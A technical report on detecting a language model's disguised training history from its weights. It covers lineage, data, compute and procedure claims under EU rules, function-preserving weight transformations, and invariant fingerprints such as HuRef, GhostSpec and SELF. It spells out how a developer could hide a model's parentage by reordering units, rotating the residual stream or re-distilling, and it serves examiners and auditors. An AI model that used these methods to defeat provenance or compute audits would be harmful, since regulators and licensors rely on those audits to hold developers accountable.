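# Disguised Training History in Model Weights: What an Examiner Can Still Detect

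## What the examiner has and what must be decided

A large language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers called weights. Its developer normally gives some account of how they were produced, including what the training started from, which text it used, how much computation it took and what stages it went through. This report calls that account the model's declared history, and calls whoever tests it against the finished weights the examiner. A developer with something to hide can alter the model after training to make traces of its real history harder to find.

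*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission require access to the weights of a general-purpose AI model it is evaluating. Outsiders examine published weights without permission, as they did in the dispute over whether the Korean model Solar Open began from another company's model.

### How training sets the weights

Training starts with a random initialization, in which a program draws the weights at random, so the network at first produces gibberish. The developer then feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a loss function measures how badly it predicted the token that did come next. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The training program moves every weight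 slightly in the opposite direction, then repeats the procedure on new text, often hundreds of thousands of times.

Pretraining is the long first training run on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from existing weights, usually on far less text, to give the model a speciality or a conversational manner. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student may start from its own random weights, in which case it learns the teacher's behaviour without containing the teacher's weights.

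*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats such a student as unrelated to its teacher. It calls two models independent if their training began from separately drawn random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one imitated the other. Lineage in this sense means that one model's weights descend from the other's, or that both descend from a common starting point. The model under examination is the suspect model, and the known model from which it may descend is the reference model.

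### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Tests of lineage compare particular parts of them, so the parts need names.

An embedding matrix holds one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, where d is typically a few thousand. Wherever a token appears in the input, its row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector of d numbers that passes through every layer in turn. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back.

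A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, three matrices turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key determines how heavily the earlier position's value counts in an average, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps that average back into the stream. Several heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the four matrices. Rotary position encoding represents word order by rotating pairs of coordinates in every query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so position affects the dot product only through the distance between the two tokens.

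The gated feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues it computes

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux))

Here x is the input vector, G and U are h × d matrices, D is a d × h matrix, σ is a fixed function applied to each entry, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The block has h hidden units, each consisting of one row of G, the matching row of U and the matching column of D.

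An RMSNorm comes before each of the two blocks. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. After the last layer, a final RMSNorm and one more matrix convert the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities are computed from these scores.

### Counting the computation

The usual measure of training is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that nearly everyone still uses:

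C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of weights and D is now the number of tokens processed (no longer the matrix above), so a token processed twice counts twice. The six is the number of operations per weight per token in a training step, which *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, counts in detail. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass needs two more matrix products, one to carry the error signal to earlier layers and one to compute the weight's gradient, and each takes another two operations. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7×10^9) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^22 operations.

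The rule is approximate because it leaves out the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text, and Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings from N. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts only the active weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large dense transformers and require a developer's estimate to be accurate only to within 30%.

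An examiner who doubts a declared amount of compute is in practice doubting D, the number of training tokens. Anyone with the file can count the weights to get N, but the file contains no record of D, and a model's size is a poor guide to it. One worked example in the Commission's guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion weights trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5×10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million weights but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3×10^23 operations.

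### Four claims in one declaration

Suppose a developer declares that its 7-billion-weight model began from random weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, with ordinary pretraining followed by a short round of fine-tuning. This declaration contains four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

- Lineage: which weights the training started from. The Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code, has an entry for this called "Model dependencies". A developer that modified or fine-tuned a model already on the market names it there, and everyone else writes "N/A". "Trained from scratch" can come down to those three characters.
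- Data: which text went in. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires technical documentation on the type and provenance of the data and the number of data points, according to the list in *AI Act Documents*. Developers must also publish a summary, for which the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* suggests naming the main collections.
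- Amount of compute: how many operations the training took. The same documentation list asks for this figure and for the training time.
- Procedure: the methods, their order and their proportions. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, gives as an example the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its outputs.

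No single measure of similarity between models can settle all four. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) put 250 fixed knowledge probes to 32 open-weight models and measured how far the tokens favoured in the models' late layers overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tunes of the same base model scored 0.39, and pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.22. But models trained independently on identical data scored higher than either, at 0.48. A correction for shared vocabulary narrowed the gap, but the independently trained models still scored 0.35 against 0.33 for the fine-tunes. An examiner who took a high score as proof of copied weights would therefore have wrongly accused developers who had trained their models independently.

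Tests on the weights can distinguish lineage from shared behaviour. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared the structure of weight matrices across layers, after removing the component that training tends to produce in every model of this type. On its benchmarks, which used small networks and GPT-2 models, every descendant scored above every independent or distilled model. Such a test can't show whether two models were trained on the same data, because models can be trained on the same text without sharing any weights.

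The training procedure leaves another kind of trace. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) starts from the observation that later training examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones, as on a reused parchment. The order of the data therefore leaves a trace distinct from that of its content. Evidence about the amount of compute has to be indirect, because no part of a transformer records the number of training steps.

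### Two false declarations

Of the two lies that matter most, the first is claiming to have trained a model from scratch when it was derived from somebody else's. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it came from a base model through post-processing, such as further training or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). The second is understating how much training a model received, which a developer can do even when the model is entirely its own.

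Llemma shows why a model's lineage and the amount of its further training need separate treatment. It is an openly acknowledged descendant of Meta's Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues put its further training at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of what Llama 2 itself had received. If it had been trained on only 75 billion, its lineage would be the same, but its legal position in Europe might be different. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of a new one, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so 750 billion is just above the threshold. A developer who trained on that many tokens but declared 600 billion would appear to be at 30%, which is below it.

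A regulator cares about the amount because legal duties depend on it. In the EU, 10^23 operations is the indicative mark of a general-purpose model. Above 10^25, the law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must give notice within two weeks, assess risks and report incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* dates enforcement, including fines, from August 2026. The upper figure may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Probably no one can detect small understatements. The 7-billion-weight model above would cross 10^23 at about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of the declared 2 trillion, but an error of that size is within the 30% that the Commission tolerates from honest developers. Understatements by a factor of two or ten are the ones worth looking for.

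Lineage matters to the same regulator partly because it affects the compute total. To determine whether a model passes 10^25 operations, the European Commission counts the compute that went into any weights the developer reused. If a base model took 8×10^24 operations to train and a developer adds 3×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer claims to have started from random weights, the declared total is only 3×10^24, even though that figure is accurate for the added training.

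For a treaty body, the amount of compute used in training could itself be the violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider an agreement that caps the compute used in any training run, because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk. They expect would-be violators to be well-resourced states. Lineage matters too because a small declared run might have started from a large undeclared model, in which case someone carried out the large run that produced that model.

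A licensor mostly wants to know whether the weights descend from its licensed model. If they do, the licence terms may apply; otherwise the licensor has a much weaker claim. The declared amount of training is a useful cross-check. If it is too small to produce such a capable model from random weights, the licensor has reason to suspect that training started from another model's weights.

### Three disguises and three levels of access

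Shavit assumes a developer will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer has three broad ways to disguise a model's history, and some take far more resources than others.

Rewriting the weights takes the least compute. Certain rearrangements, such as listing the hidden units of a feed-forward block in a different order, leave the output the same for every input and require no training. The compute needed for further training depends on the number of extra tokens. For the 7-billion-weight model, another billion tokens takes 4.2×10^19 operations, a two-thousandth of the original run. This is light fine-tuning, meaning further training that uses a very small share of the original compute.

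In re-distillation, the compute-intensive option, the developer trains a freshly initialized network to imitate the old one, then discards the old one. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* counts six operations per student weight for each token, as in ordinary training, plus two per teacher weight, because the teacher has to score every training sequence. If the teacher and student are the same size, each token takes a third more compute than in ordinary training, though the number of tokens may be quite different.

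After re-distillation, the student is independent of its teacher as Zhu and colleagues define the term. Its developer can therefore say truthfully that the weights were "trained from scratch" without disclosing the distillation. The "Model dependencies" entry covers modification and fine-tuning but does not mention distillation. The European Commission also does not require developers to count the compute used to train the teacher. To detect an undeclared teacher, an examiner has to look for inherited behaviour in the student.

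Examiners have different levels of access to a model. Those with the weights can compare matrices directly, run the model on any input and record everything it computes. Some have only outputs with probabilities, typically through a company's online interface. They can measure the probability the model assigns to a given passage but cannot inspect its internal computations. Others have only text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* includes this last case, in which the developer of an open model must judge whether text that someone else produced came from a derivative of the model.

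An examiner who has the weights also has the other two levels of access, because running the model produces both probabilities and text. But comparing weights requires those of both models. If the suspected parent is a closed model whose owner will not cooperate, the examiner can only compare outputs, even with full access to the suspect model. The finished weights are also only the end point of the training run. The data, intermediate copies of the weights and logs are part of the training records, which the developer may not have kept.

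## Which changes to the weights leave behaviour unchanged

A function-preserving transformation changes the weights but leaves the output the same for every input. Reordering hidden units is one example, and transformers allow several others. These transformations work because the output often depends on two neighbouring matrices only through their combined effect, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. An examiner has to know them before choosing what to measure, because a developer can alter any quantity they affect without changing the model's behaviour.

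### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

The feed-forward block f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)) outputs a sum of the columns of D, each multiplied by the activation of its hidden unit. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so reordering the hidden units leaves the output unchanged, provided each unit's rows in G and U move together with its column in D.

In symbols, let π be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by π reorders the rows of a matrix, and its transpose πᵀ reverses the reordering. The change is

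(G, U, D) → (πG, πU, Dπᵀ)

Because σ acts on each entry separately, σ(πGx) = πσ(Gx). Reordering two vectors by π and then multiplying them entry by entry gives the same result as multiplying them first and then reordering the product. The new block therefore computes Dπᵀπ(σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)), which equals the old output because πᵀπ is the identity matrix.

A developer can also multiply a unit's row of U by any nonzero number c and divide its column of D by c. This multiplies the unit's number by c but leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. It works for any σ, because Ux does not pass through σ. Gx does, so a row of G can be rescaled this way only if σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition, but sigmoid and tanh do not, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. SiLU,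 the usual choice in gated blocks, multiplies z by the sigmoid of z and does not meet the condition either.

A block with two units, where σ is ReLU, is small enough to check by hand. The altered version below swaps the two units, then multiplies one row of U by 10 and divides the matching column of D by 10.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of G | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (1, 1) |
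| Rows of U | (1, 0) and (1, 2) | (1, 2) and (10, 0) |
| Columns of D | (1, 0) and (2, −1) | (2, −1) and (0.1, 0) |

For the input x = (2, 1), the original block has Gx = (3, 1) and Ux = (2, 4). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the units produce 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, and the output is 6 × (1, 0) + 4 × (2, −1) = (14, −4). The altered block has Gx = (1, 3) and Ux = (4, 20). Its units produce 4 and 60, and the output is 4 × (2, −1) + 60 × (0.1, 0) = (14, −4). For x = (1, 2), where ReLU sets one unit to zero, both blocks output (3, 0). The two blocks give the same output for every input, although nine of their twelve weights differ.

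The number of possible orders grows as the factorial of the number of hidden units. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward block, which allows 11,008! orders, or about 10^39,700, far too many to try one by one. A developer can also choose a different order in each of the model's 32 layers.

### Changes inside attention

In an attention head, only an average stands between the value matrix, W_V, and the head's slice of the output matrix, W_O. Averaging is linear, so the head's output depends on these two matrices only through their product W_O W_V. For any invertible matrix C, the change

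W_V → C W_V, W_O → W_O C⁻¹

leaves the product as it was. C can rotate the head's internal coordinates, stretch them or mix them. Where several query heads share one set of keys and values, as in many recent models, all the heads in the group have to use the same C, a constraint that *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models at low precision, applies to rotations. The heads themselves can also change places if their matrices move together, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, lists this with the other attention symmetries.

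Queries and keys would have the same freedom if the model ignored word order. The score between a query W_Q x and a key W_K y is their dot product, so multiplying the query matrix by C and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of C would leave the score unchanged. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) assume this much freedom in *SELF*, a method for detecting copied models, but their formula for attention omits the rotary position encoding that most current models use.

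With rotary encoding, the score for two tokens n positions apart is (W_Q x)ᵀ Θₙ (W_K y), where Θₙ rotates each pair of coordinates by n times that pair's own angle. After the change, Cᵀ and its inverse stand on either side of Θₙ. They cancel for every n only if Cᵀ commutes with Θₙ, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A matrix that mixes pairs rotating at different speeds does not commute with Θₙ. Within one pair, only rotations, uniform stretches and combinations of the two do. So a developer can only rotate a query pair and the matching key pair by the same angle, and multiply the query pair by a number r while dividing the key pair by r. For a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 128 numbers to choose instead of 16,384.

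*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single attention block with rotary encoding, the only weight changes that leave its behaviour unchanged are these turns and stretches, an invertible matrix C for each value–output pair, and the reordering of heads. The theorem requires that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads compute the same scores. Almost all randomly chosen weights meet these conditions.

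Other papers give shorter lists. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents another method for detecting copies, includes the turns but not the stretches. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) allows only sign flips, because its method, MDIR, is also meant to cover models that normalize queries and keys before comparing them.

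### Rotating the whole residual stream

The changes so far stay inside one block, but another affects every layer at once. It uses an orthogonal matrix R, which satisfies RᵀR = I and therefore preserves the length of every vector it multiplies. Orthogonal matrices include rotations, reflections, coordinate reorderings and coordinate sign flips.

Suppose for now that RMSNorm has no learned gain. Since R preserves length, normalizing a rotated vector gives the rotated version of the normalized vector. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this fact to rotate an entire transformer:

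- Each token's embedding e becomes Re, so the residual stream starts out rotated.
- Each matrix W that reads from the stream (query, key, value, G and U) becomes WRᵀ. The Rᵀ cancels the rotation, so the block computes what it computed before.
- Each matrix W that writes to the stream (the attention output matrix and D) becomes RW, so the block adds a rotated copy of its old result.
- The final scoring matrix W becomes WRᵀ, and the token scores come out unchanged.

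All the layers must use the same R, because each one adds its result to a stream that the earlier layers have already rotated. Zhang and Goldstein also prove the converse, that only orthogonal linear maps pass through the gainless norm in this way. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated models to make them smaller by cutting away the least important coordinates, not to disguise them.

The table shows how much freedom each kind of change allows in Llama 2 7B, which has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions in each layer.

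| Change | What a developer can choose |
|---|---|
| Order of hidden units | about 10^39,700 orders in each layer |
| Scale of hidden units | 11,008 numbers in each layer |
| Order of heads | about 10^35 orders in each layer |
| Value–output matrices | 524,288 numbers in each layer |
| Query–key pairs | 4,096 numbers in each layer |
| Rotation of the stream | 8,386,560 numbers for the whole model |

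Excluding the orderings, this comes to about 26 million adjustable numbers, or 0.4% of the number of weights. Yet a single rotation of the stream changes almost every weight in the file.

### A disagreement about RMSNorm

Zeng and colleagues' theorem about the residual stream of transformers with RMSNorm permits only three changes to the embeddings: multiplying them all by one constant, reordering their coordinates and flipping the signs of coordinates. Zhang and Goldstein permit a much wider set of changes for the same kind of transformer, namely multiplication by any orthogonal matrix. An examiner needs to know which set to guard against.

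*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, shows that rescaling the whole input does not change the output. Real implementations add a tiny number before dividing, to avoid division by zero, so Zeng and colleagues adjust that number to keep the outputs matching exactly.

They disagree about rotation because of the learned gain. Write n(s) for the stream s divided by its root mean square, and diag(g) for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The norm then computes diag(g) n(s). Zeng and colleagues require the norm's new output to be a rotated copy of its old output. That takes new gains g′ for which

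diag(g′) = R diag(g) Rᵀ

and the right-hand side is usually not diagonal. With two coordinates, gains of 2 and 1 and a rotation by 45 degrees, it has 1.5 in both diagonal positions and 0.5 in the other two. RMSNorm stores one gain per coordinate, so it has nowhere to put the 0.5s. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs does keep the matrix diagonal, which is why those changes are on the list.

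The norm's output goes straight into a matrix W, so the gains g affect the model's output only through the product W diag(g) n(s). A developer can therefore multiply W by diag(g) once, save the result as the new W and set all the gains to 1. The model's output stays the same, and the gains no longer obstruct a rotation.

In the same small example, suppose one row of W is (3, 5) and the normalized stream is (1, 1). The gains turn the stream into (2, 1), so the output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. Absorbing the gains changes the row to (6, 5), and rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 7.78). The same rotation turns the normalized stream into about (0, 1.41), so the output is 0.71 × 0 + 7.78 × 1.41, which is again 11 apart from rounding.

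Ashkboos and colleagues absorb the gains in this way before rotating. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models so that they lose less accuracy at low precision, and *TPLA* (2025), a paper on faster inference, do the same. Zhang and Goldstein leave the step implicit, which makes the conflict look greater than it is. The theorem of Zeng and colleagues applies when the norm alone must preserve the rotation. For a whole model, the longer list is correct, and a test that corrects only for reordering and sign flips is not guaranteed to work after a general rotation.

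Gains of exactly 1 throughout a model would suggest that somebody had absorbed the original gains into the matrices that follow them, since training would hardly produce such values by chance. Ordinary-looking gains are only weak evidence that nobody rescaled the weights, because scale can be moved between a gain and the next matrix without changing the model's behaviour. If a model uses one matrix for both the embeddings and the final scores, absorbing the last gain changes only the scoring matrix, so the developer would have to store the two separately.

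Some older models, such as GPT-2, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This removes the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that arbitrary rotations therefore do not preserve the model's behaviour. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

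### Whether the list is complete

Researchers studied which weights give the same function before transformers existed. Tran and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen among the early work. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann showed that, for a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and no redundant units, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering the units and flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit.

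In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied deep ReLU networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they constructed a network whose only equivalents come from reordering units and rescaling them by positive numbers. They call these "the only function-preserving weight transformations", which is true of changes that work for every setting of the weights, though a particular network may allow others.

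According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), the networks that allow extra changes of this kind fill a region of positive volume in the space of possible weights, so a random draw has some chance of landing there. For example, if a unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it always outputs zero, because its inputs come from ReLU and are never negative. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing the network's behaviour.

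Nobody has a complete list of the weight changes that leave a trained transformer's behaviour unchanged. Tran and colleagues know of no work that fully describes the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and their own theorem covers a single attention block. A change in one layer might cancel a change in another, and studies of single layers would not find this. Trained weights may also break the theorem's conditions. For instance, if two hidden units have identical rows in G and U, only the sum of their columns in D matters, and a developer can divide that sum between them in any proportion. Zhang and Goldstein give units with shared input weights as a reason the set of equivalent models can gain extra dimensions.

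The theorems also assume a wider range of inputs than a language model receives. The theorem of Tran and colleagues assumes that two blocks agree on every possible sequence of vectors, but a language model receives only sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so its inner layers may never encounter some of those vectors. Weights that differ only in their response to vectors the layers never encounter give the same text and probabilities. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a simple case in which changes to a network's first layer have no effect because the data never vary in the affected direction.

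If a known change brings the suspect model into close agreement with the reference model, that agreement needs an explanation. But because the list of known changes is incomplete, a suspect that fails to match after all of them might still be a copy that somebody altered in an unlisted way. Zhang and Goldstein concede that their method might miss even some combinations of the changes they list.

### Why direct comparison fails

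The most obvious test of lineage is to compare the numbers in matching positions of two files. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In the two-unit example, the original and altered versions of G have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, although they differ only in the order of their rows.

Large models behave in much the same way. A random reordering leaves on average one unit in its original position, however many units there are, so in a block with 11,008 units the examiner would compare almost every unit with an unrelated one. After a random rotation of the stream, even correctly matched rows no longer resemble each other. The score falls to about the level of two independent models, and an examiner who relied on it would fail to detect a direct copy.

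Such a change doesn't alter the model's history, because it involves no further training. The weights still come from the same random initialization, data, amount of compute and training procedure, so a false declaration about that history remains false.

Direct comparison works on many descendants that nobody has disguised, because fine-tuning normally leaves units in place. In Zhang and Goldstein's explanation, moving the weights along a symmetry does not change the loss, so the gradient never points in that direction. They conclude that, under ideal conditions, a model's position along the symmetry does not change from initialization.

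*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives an example showing that this conclusion does not follow from the gradient alone. A small two-layer linear network has four independent continuous symmetries, but training conserves only three independent quantities. The symmetry without a conserved quantity of its own is a rotation, like a rotation of the residual stream. Training could therefore cause some drift along such a rotation, and the amount has to be measured.

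Gradual drift in the weights is very different from thousands of hidden units changing places. An examiner who finds such a change can reasonably ask the developer to explain who reordered the units and why. The examiner can ask the same about a rotation, but it may be an innocent result of compression software.

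## Measuring quantities that reordering and rotation cannot change

An examiner can leave a disguise in place and compute only invariants, which are quantities that the disguise cannot change. In the two-unit example above, the product DU is a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (−1, −2) in both versions, even though the altered G looked unrelated to the original. Swapping the units only reorders the terms of a sum, and the factor of 10 in U cancels the factor of 0.1 in D. The swap also leaves the product DG unchanged, but the rescaling lowers its first entry from 3 to 2.1. The examiner therefore has to choose products in which every permitted change cancels.

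### How the cancellation works

Attention offers two such products. One is W_O W_V, in which the C applied to the value matrix cancels the C⁻¹ applied to the output matrix. The other is W_Qᵀ W_K. If a developer multiplies the query matrix by C and the key matrix by the inverse transpose, C⁻ᵀ, the product becomes

(C W_Q)ᵀ(C⁻ᵀ W_K) = W_Qᵀ Cᵀ C⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

This covers every change to queries and keys that rotary encoding allows.

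Rotating the residual stream by R turns either product, M, into R M Rᵀ, so the rotation does not cancel completely. An examiner can remove the remaining R in two ways.

The first uses singular values. Any matrix can be written as M = AΣBᵀ, where A and B are orthogonal and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Those numbers are the singular values, the factors by which M stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. After the rotation,

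R M Rᵀ = (RA) Σ (RB)ᵀ

RA and RB are still orthogonal, so Σ is unchanged. The same argument works if the rotations on the two sides differ.

An uneven stretch changes the singular values of a single matrix. Suppose W_V is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, W_O is the identity matrix, and C doubles the first coordinate. Multiplying W_V by C changes its singular values from 3 and 1 to 6 and 1, and multiplying W_O by the inverse of C changes its singular values from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1. The product of the two matrices still has singular values 3 and 1.

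The second way uses tokens as fixed reference points. The rotation turns two token embeddings a and b into Ra and Rb, and the matrix M into RMRᵀ, so aᵀMb becomes (Ra)ᵀ(RMRᵀ)(Rb), which equals aᵀMb.

If the model has learned gains, the developer may have absorbed them before rotating. This changes M, so its singular values no longer match those computed from the original file. With either method, the examiner can correct for this by absorbing the gains in both models before computing anything.

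### HuRef's three terms

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, use tokens as the reference points. They put the embeddings of K chosen tokens in the rows of a matrix X and compute three K × K matrices for a layer. Apart from transpositions, these are:

- M_a = X W_Qᵀ W_K Xᵀ
- M_b = X W_O W_V Xᵀ
- M_f = X D U Xᵀ

Their third formula assumes a feed-forward block with only two matrices. In a gated block, DU is the version that stays the same under rescaling as well as reordering. They considered only reorderings of the stream's coordinates, but the algebra holds for any rotation, provided the examiner has dealt with the gains.

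The K tokens are the rarest ones that still occur in a large standard corpus. Later training changes the embeddings of rare tokens least, and leaving out tokens that never occur in the corpus excludes most tokens added to the vocabulary. HuRef uses only the last two layers, so each model's fingerprint is six matrices. The score is the cosine similarity between two fingerprints, multiplied by 100.

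On HuRef's similarity measure, fourteen descendants of seven base models scored 99.56 on average against their parents. Thirteen descendants of the original LLaMA-7B scored between 82.56 and 99.97 against it, while Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, scored 3.16. Pairs drawn from 28 independently trained models averaged 0.38. In another test, HuRef picked the right parent from 18 candidates for all 51 descendants. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same perfect result on 48 models from six families.

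Picking the closest parent is easier than the examiner's task, because the procedure always selects a parent, even for a model that has none. The results on the 28 independent models are better evidence that HuRef would not falsely match an innocent developer's model to a parent.

The choice of tokens is a weak point because an accuser can search for tokens that make two unrelated models look similar, as Zhang and colleagues showed in *SELF*. Fixing a rule for choosing tokens before anyone looks at the suspect model would prevent this.

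HuRef can also compare a closed model with another model when the closed model's owner won't release its weights. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then a zero-knowledge proof that a similarity score was computed correctly from them. Anyone with the other model can check the proof without learning the private weights.

### Whether reordering defeats HuRef

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method for comparing models' internal activations, reports that reordering made HuRef's score fall to nearly zero. Its measurements support this for only one of three models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score after reordering was 0.19 for Llama 2 7B, but 0.98 for Mistral 7B and 0.99 for Qwen1.5 7B.

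The reordering probably did not preserve each model's function. If it had, the score would mathematically have to be 1 in all three cases. The same experiment also compared the models' outputs before and after reordering and found a similarity of 0, which a function-preserving change cannot produce. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 1 for the same kind of output comparison on a separately reordered copy of Llama 2 7B. Most likely, the REEF experiment moved some columns without making the matching changes elsewhere. It is unclear why Llama 2's score fell so much further than the other two.

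Another REEF result suggests that the experiment computed HuRef's score incorrectly. The weights of FuseLLM, a model made by combining Llama 2 with two others, had a direct cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2's, but HuRef's score for the pair was 0.10. Weights that close should give nearly identical products.

REEF's finding that long fine-tuning lowers HuRef's score is more credible. The score fell to 0.50 for a descendant of Llama 2 trained on another 13 billion tokens, and to 0.23 for Llemma, which was retrained far more heavily. The exact figures may suffer from the same fault, but Zeng and colleagues, who developed the later method AWM and include some of the people behind HuRef, also found that HuRef is not robust to extensive further training. So heavy retraining is a good reason to distrust a low HuRef score, but reordering is not.

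### Spectra of attention products

Wang and colleagues' GhostSpec method computes the singular values of W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V in every layer. It keeps the largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and measures the average squared difference between two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, it pairs the layers, keeping them in order, to minimize the total difference. A second version, GhostSpec-corr, reduces each set of singular values to its mean and compares how that mean changes from layer to layer.

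With GhostSpec's main version, a rescaled copy and a reordered copy of Llama 2 7B both scored 0.976, the same as an ordinary fine-tune. Direct cosine similarity fell to 0.60 for the rescaled copy and 0.39 for the reordered one. Llemma scored 0.953 with GhostSpec, and a version of Llama 2 cut down to 1.3 billion weights scored 0.889. Further training seems to damage this fingerprint less than HuRef's, perhaps because fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values, which GhostSpec discards.

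On 55 pairs of models, the main version reached an F1 score of 0.9867 and GhostSpec-corr 0.9730. F1 combines the share of related pairs that a test finds with the share of its accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect. With 55 pairs, a score of 0.9867 requires 37 correct accusations and one error, so only 17 or 18 of the pairs were unrelated. Even with no false accusations among 18 unrelated pairs, a false positive rate of 15% could not be ruled out at 95% confidence. Both scores are also the best that any cut-off could achieve on those pairs, and a cut-off fixed in advance might do worse.

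SELF uses only queries and keys. It takes the singular values of W_Qᵀ W_K and the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it preserves. A paired change turns the smaller matrix into C(W_Q W_Kᵀ)C⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, and a rotation of the stream cancels inside it. The two sets of numbers are not independent evidence because both describe W_Qᵀ W_K, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_Q W_Kᵀ.

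Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on model families including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B. They report that it still recognized descendants after fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, which removes some of the weights. They also cite a theorem of Hermann Weyl's that explains why light fine-tuning changes singular values only slightly. If training adds a matrix Δ to M, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of Δ. Eigenvalues, however, can sometimes move a long way after a small change to the weights.

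The table assumes that the examiner has absorbed the gains in both models, a step that the formulas in HuRef, GhostSpec and SELF omit.

| Quantity | After reordering hidden units | After rotating the stream | After an uneven stretch inside a head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | changed | changed | changed |
| Singular values of one attention matrix | same | same | changed |
| HuRef's terms | same | same | same |
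| GhostSpec's and SELF's values | same | same | same |
| Standard deviation of one attention matrix | same | almost the same | changed |

### The price of invariance

No change in the table affects a model's number of layers, but that number cannot identify a parent because thousands of models share it. Other invariants have the same problem to a lesser degree. The more changes leave a statistic the same, the more models share its value, including some unrelated ones.

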